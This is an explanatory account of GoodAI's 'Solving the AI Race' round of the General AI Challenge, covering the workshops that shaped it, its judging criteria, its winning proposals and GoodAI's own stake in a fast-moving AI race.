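A repeat of the 2017 round almost certainly never took place. Afanasjeva's March 2018 slides on the Challenge covered the 2017 round and the AI race but not a repeat, and GoodAI's archive of results contains only those two rounds. GoodAI's *Collaborations* page lists the GoodAI Grants and the Animal-AI Olympics. GoodAI doesn't appear to have announced a cancellation.

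The Animal-AI Olympics was the closest thing to a successor. GoodAI promoted it in 2019 as a test of agents on 100 tasks whose exact details the organisers kept secret, and entrants could again train in a public environment. But the agents had to see and move around, which GoodAI had deliberately left out in 2017, and each task did not build on the one before.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, held in July and August 2025, also tested how well agents learn in unfamiliar settings. Agents had to explore three private games and complete as many levels as they could. The winner, StochasticGoose, completed 18 levels and scored 12.58 per cent, and the runner-up completed 13 and scored 6.71 per cent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) presented the games as evidence of a gap between humans and AI. The competition scores are more than a year old and probably understate what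 the best systems can do now.

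## Why did the contest add a societal round, and how was it judged?

GoodAI began preparing a round on the AI race in May 2017, while entrants in the first round were still building their agents. Entrants in the new round submitted written proposals instead of software. GoodAI couldn't test the proposals the way it had tested the agents, so five judges scored them on criteria such as impact and feasibility.

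### From technical milestones to the AI race

At the launch, Rosa described the problems ahead only as milestones on the way to general AI. On the contest's website, GoodAI invited the public to suggest "future rounds and milestones" without mentioning safety or society. Afanasjeva told RE•WORK that GoodAI wanted general AI to be "both beneficial and safe" and promised "more technical and theoretical rounds", though a theoretical round could still have been about learning algorithms. She also called the contest "citizen science" at the launch, a label Rosa didn't use in his own posts about the Challenge until September.

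The first clear sign of a round about society came from a workshop that the AI Roadmap Institute held at GoodAI's Prague office on 29 May (GoodAI's events page gives the 28th). In *Avoiding the Precipice*, Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017) described the workshop as the first step towards a round on avoiding the race to build general AI. They expected the first general AI to improve so quickly that no rival could catch up. If developers believe this, they see little value in coming second and have a reason to cut slow safety work.

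They illustrated the problem with two roadmaps. One is a timeline of the period before general AI exists. It places the people involved, their actions and the risks beside the stage they affect most. The other starts when a hypothetical company, C1, has built a general AI. It branches whenever the company, a government or a rogue actor makes a decision, and traffic-light colours show how well each branch ends. They wanted to compare such scenarios and look for ways to prevent the bad ones.

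The group also considered how developers could cooperate if they disagreed about when general AI would arrive. They asked what a roadmap should look like if there were a 25 per cent chance of general AI within 15 years and a 75 per cent chance of its taking between 15 and 400. They suggested working together on problems that matter either way, such as making AI systems' decisions understandable. Developers could build trust by first cooperating where little was at stake, and an "AI safety helpline" could advise people who didn't want to reveal what they were building. But the group warned, citing a 2016 model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, that some forms of cooperation might seem sensible and still make development less safe.

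Their account was public by 6 September, when GoodAI linked to it in a one-paragraph notice, *AVOIDING THE PRECIPICE* (2017). On 30 September Rosa announced that a round called "Race Avoidance" would open in November. GoodAI then held another workshop, in Tokyo on 13 October, with 14 participants, including researchers from Cambridge, the University of Tokyo and Peking University. In their report on it, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership postponed the round to 18 January 2018 so that partners and the public could help design it.

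They also changed its subject. The Prague group and Rosa's September announcement had dealt with developers who neglect safety or break agreements to be first. *Report from the AI Race Avoidance Workshop, Tokyo* (Rosa, 2017) added the danger that a few people would keep the benefits of AI for themselves. It also dropped the goal of avoiding the race. The organisers now wanted to guide or manage competition, because it can encourage people to focus and bring out the best solutions, and they said that the round's title would probably change. The report still used the old title on 4 December, but the round opened six weeks later as "Solving the AI Race".

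### What entrants had to do

Entrants had until 18 May 2018 to propose ways of dealing with the two dangers: neglect of safety for the sake of speed, and benefits that reach only a few. The primary objective, according to Afanasjeva's slides, was to find one or more solutions to reduce the risks of the race. The secondary objectives were to start a discussion that would help people understand the race, to raise awareness of it and to collect as diverse a pool of ideas as possible. In October, Rosa and colleagues had also hoped to learn how to bring the values of people in their own teams and alliances closer together.

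In *Launch of “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge*, Rosa (2018) called this the contest's first non-technical round, said the advisory board had helped create it, and invited people from all disciplines to enter. Each entry needed an English summary of at most two pages and could include a longer text with no length limit. GoodAI accepted policies that someone could act on immediately, answers to specific questions about the race, frameworks for analysing it, roadmaps, and "meta-solutions", which were better ways of approaching the problem. Entrants could model how a race might unfold, map the companies and governments taking part, or outline a doctoral project for a university or company to sponsor.

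This breadth suited the secondary objectives better than the primary one. A map of who is racing to develop AI may help people understand the problem without reducing any risk, but it competed for the same prizes as a policy proposal.

### The five criteria and the judges

GoodAI's plans for the judging changed too. Afanasjeva and colleagues had proposed two stages. Experts would choose the most promising ideas, and industry leaders would then assess the top ten and perhaps a few others, including potential breakthroughs that weren't yet practical. The launch announcement that Danaylov shared mentioned a single panel and only two standards, a proposal's potential to bring about a good future and its practicality. By the time of the results there were five criteria, each scored from 0 to 3:

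- **Impact:** how far the proposal could raise the chances of a good future for humanity.
- **Feasibility:** how practical it would be to carry out.
- **Acceptance:** how likely the people and organisations involved would be to agree to it, for example by pledging publicly to follow a strategy.
- **Integrity:** how ethical it was, including whether it put anyone at a disadvantage or ignored differences in values.
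- **Novelty:** whether anyone had suggested it before.

Acceptance covered some of what the industry stage would have tested, except that the judges now had to guess what industry leaders would think.

GoodAI's staff read all the entries and gave the judges an anonymised shortlist. According to Rosa, the judges scored it independently and then met to count the scores. GoodAI named five judges: Danit Gal of Keio University, who had attended the Tokyo workshop; Virginia Dignum of TU Delft; Roman Yampolskiy, who had also been on the first-round jury; Rodolfo Rosini, a partner at the start-up accelerator Zeroth.ai; and Rosa himself. Removing the names made it harder to favour well-known authors, though a judge who knew the field might have recognised some of the ideas. GoodAI's staff still had influence over the result, because an entry they left off the shortlist couldn't win.

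In the first round, GoodAI could count the tasks that an agent had passed, and anyone with the agent and the tasks could have repeated the count. To score a plan for acceptance, judges had to predict how companies and governments would react to it, even though most of those companies and governments would never see it. If one judge gave a plan 1 and another gave it 3, no experiment could show which was right. GoodAI had decided to use only objective tests in future programming rounds, but it had no such test for a policy.

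A proposal can easily score high on impact and low on acceptance, or the reverse. In an invented example, a treaty lets inspectors shut down any laboratory that fails a safety check. It might get 3 for impact because it would do a great deal of good if every country joined, but 0 for acceptance because hardly any country would sign. A voluntary pledge to share safety research might get 1 for impact and 3 for acceptance. The pledge would then total 4 points on these two criteria and the treaty 3, even though the pledge would do much less good if everyone adopted it.

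The pledge probably should win, because a treaty that nobody signs achieves nothing. But when the scores are added up, the treaty could still overtake the pledge with enough points for integrity and novelty. Multiplying impact by acceptance would give the treaty 0 and the pledge 3. It would also favour a proposal with 2 for each over one with 3 and 1, even though their sums are equal. GoodAI did not say whether the judges weighted the criteria. The judges did discuss the scores before choosing the winners, so they may have corrected for some of this.

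Novelty was a sensible criterion for a contest meant to find new ideas, but it does not affect whether a proposal would work. Judging on novelty also counted against familiar measures such as inspections, which may be familiar because they have worked elsewhere.

### The winning entries

Six of the 59 submissions won prizes. Gordon Worley (2018), in *Solving the AI Race Finalists*, reposted GoodAI's list of the winners, which included him. Three top-scoring entries received $3,000 each:

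- Kesavan Athimoolam, a freelancer working on a biologically inspired general AI, wrote about mitigating the problems associated with the race.
- Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on threats to human survival, and David Denkenberger, an engineering professor in Alaska, classified "global" solutions to AI safety, which would have to work for the whole world and not just for one AI system.
- Ehrik Aldana, a research fellow at a Californian law school, offered a theory of how international coordination on AI depends on the benefits and harms that those involved expect, on their capacities and on how AI development is distributed.

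Three runners-up received $2,000 each:

- David Klimek, a business consultant with a computer science degree from Prague, presented a framework for managing the risks of AI and general AI as they emerge.
- Gordon Worley, a researcher on the dangers of AI, proposed self-regulation as a way to avoid races.
- Morris Stuttard, who writes screenplays, novels and video games in Prague, and Anastasia Slabukho proposed a guild of AI engineers.

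Judging by the titles, only the last two entries centred on a specific measure, and both were runners-up. This is a little surprising, because Afanasjeva and colleagues had originally said the expert prize should preferably go to a strategy someone could act on. Both measures also rely on the people building AI to restrain themselves, which may have helped the entries on acceptance but hurt them on impact.

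The judges concluded that none of the submissions was a complete and robust solution. The 2017 jury had judged the gradual-learning designs similarly and named no winner, but this panel awarded all the prize money. The outcomes differed because the rounds had different objectives. Afanasjeva and colleagues had written before the societal round that it could meet its goal without a "perfect" solution, by advancing work on the topic and interesting more people in AI safety. Rosa said the next round would probably focus on concrete performance measures and test how robust the solutions were.

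Five of the prize winners discussed their ideas that August at a Prague conference that GoodAI co-organised. The other speakers at their session included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had taken part in both race workshops, and Hava Siegelmann of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Yampolskiy invited the winners to submit papers to a special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* on coordination and strategy for artificial superintelligence.

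### Warning against a race while trying to go fast

Rosa had described GoodAI's mission as developing general AI "as fast as possible" to help humanity. In the Tokyo report, he and his colleagues wrote that a race could develop whatever the participants' motives. Their first example, people trying to build transformative AI "as fast as possible to help humanity", closely matches GoodAI's mission statement, though they did not say that they had their own company in mind.

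They gave several reasons for working on both. Competition could be a useful stimulus, so a developer might take part in a race and still want to make it safer. If a race was already under way, keeping quiet about it would achieve nothing, while open discussion would build trust. Among the things to do at once, they listed being as transparent as possible about "our own roadmaps and motivations". They also feared that alarm in the media would lead to excessive regulation. The Prague group had likewise hoped that openness would reduce the kind of political control that "could hinder AI research". GoodAI therefore had its own interest in the round, since voluntary solutions to the race might help it avoid rules that would slow it down.

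A laboratory with no rivals could work as fast as possible and still complete every safety check. Speed and safety conflict when a check takes months and a competitor might finish first. The Tokyo participants said that coming second, or not winning at all, has to be acceptable. They suggested that developers should agree on rules as if each of them knew that somebody else would build the technology first. If GoodAI had applied this to itself, it would have had to give up some speed whenever safety required it. When it announced the round, it asked the public for practical steps but did not promise to delay any of its own work. With about 20 researchers, it would probably have changed little by slowing down alone, which is a fair argument for seeking a solution that many developers could adopt.

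The conflict was sharper for the kind of AI that GoodAI was building. Rosa and colleagues assumed that a widely recognised, winner-takes-all race to "recursive" general AI, meaning a system that improves itself, would begin at some point, possibly in 15 years. In the biographical note under his posts opening and closing the round, Rosa described his daily work as research on a general AI design based on recursive self-improvement.

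Nobody outside GoodAI seems to have pressed the company on this publicly. In the launch announcement, Yampolskiy warned that researchers in a race trade "getting it done right" for "getting it done right now", but he was speaking as one of the contest's advisers and did not mention GoodAI's mission. The only comment under Rosa's December post came from Arthur T. Murray, who described himself as an independent AI scholar. He agreed that avoiding a race to AI was good, then said he was trying to accelerate AI progress and encouraged readers to install his program.
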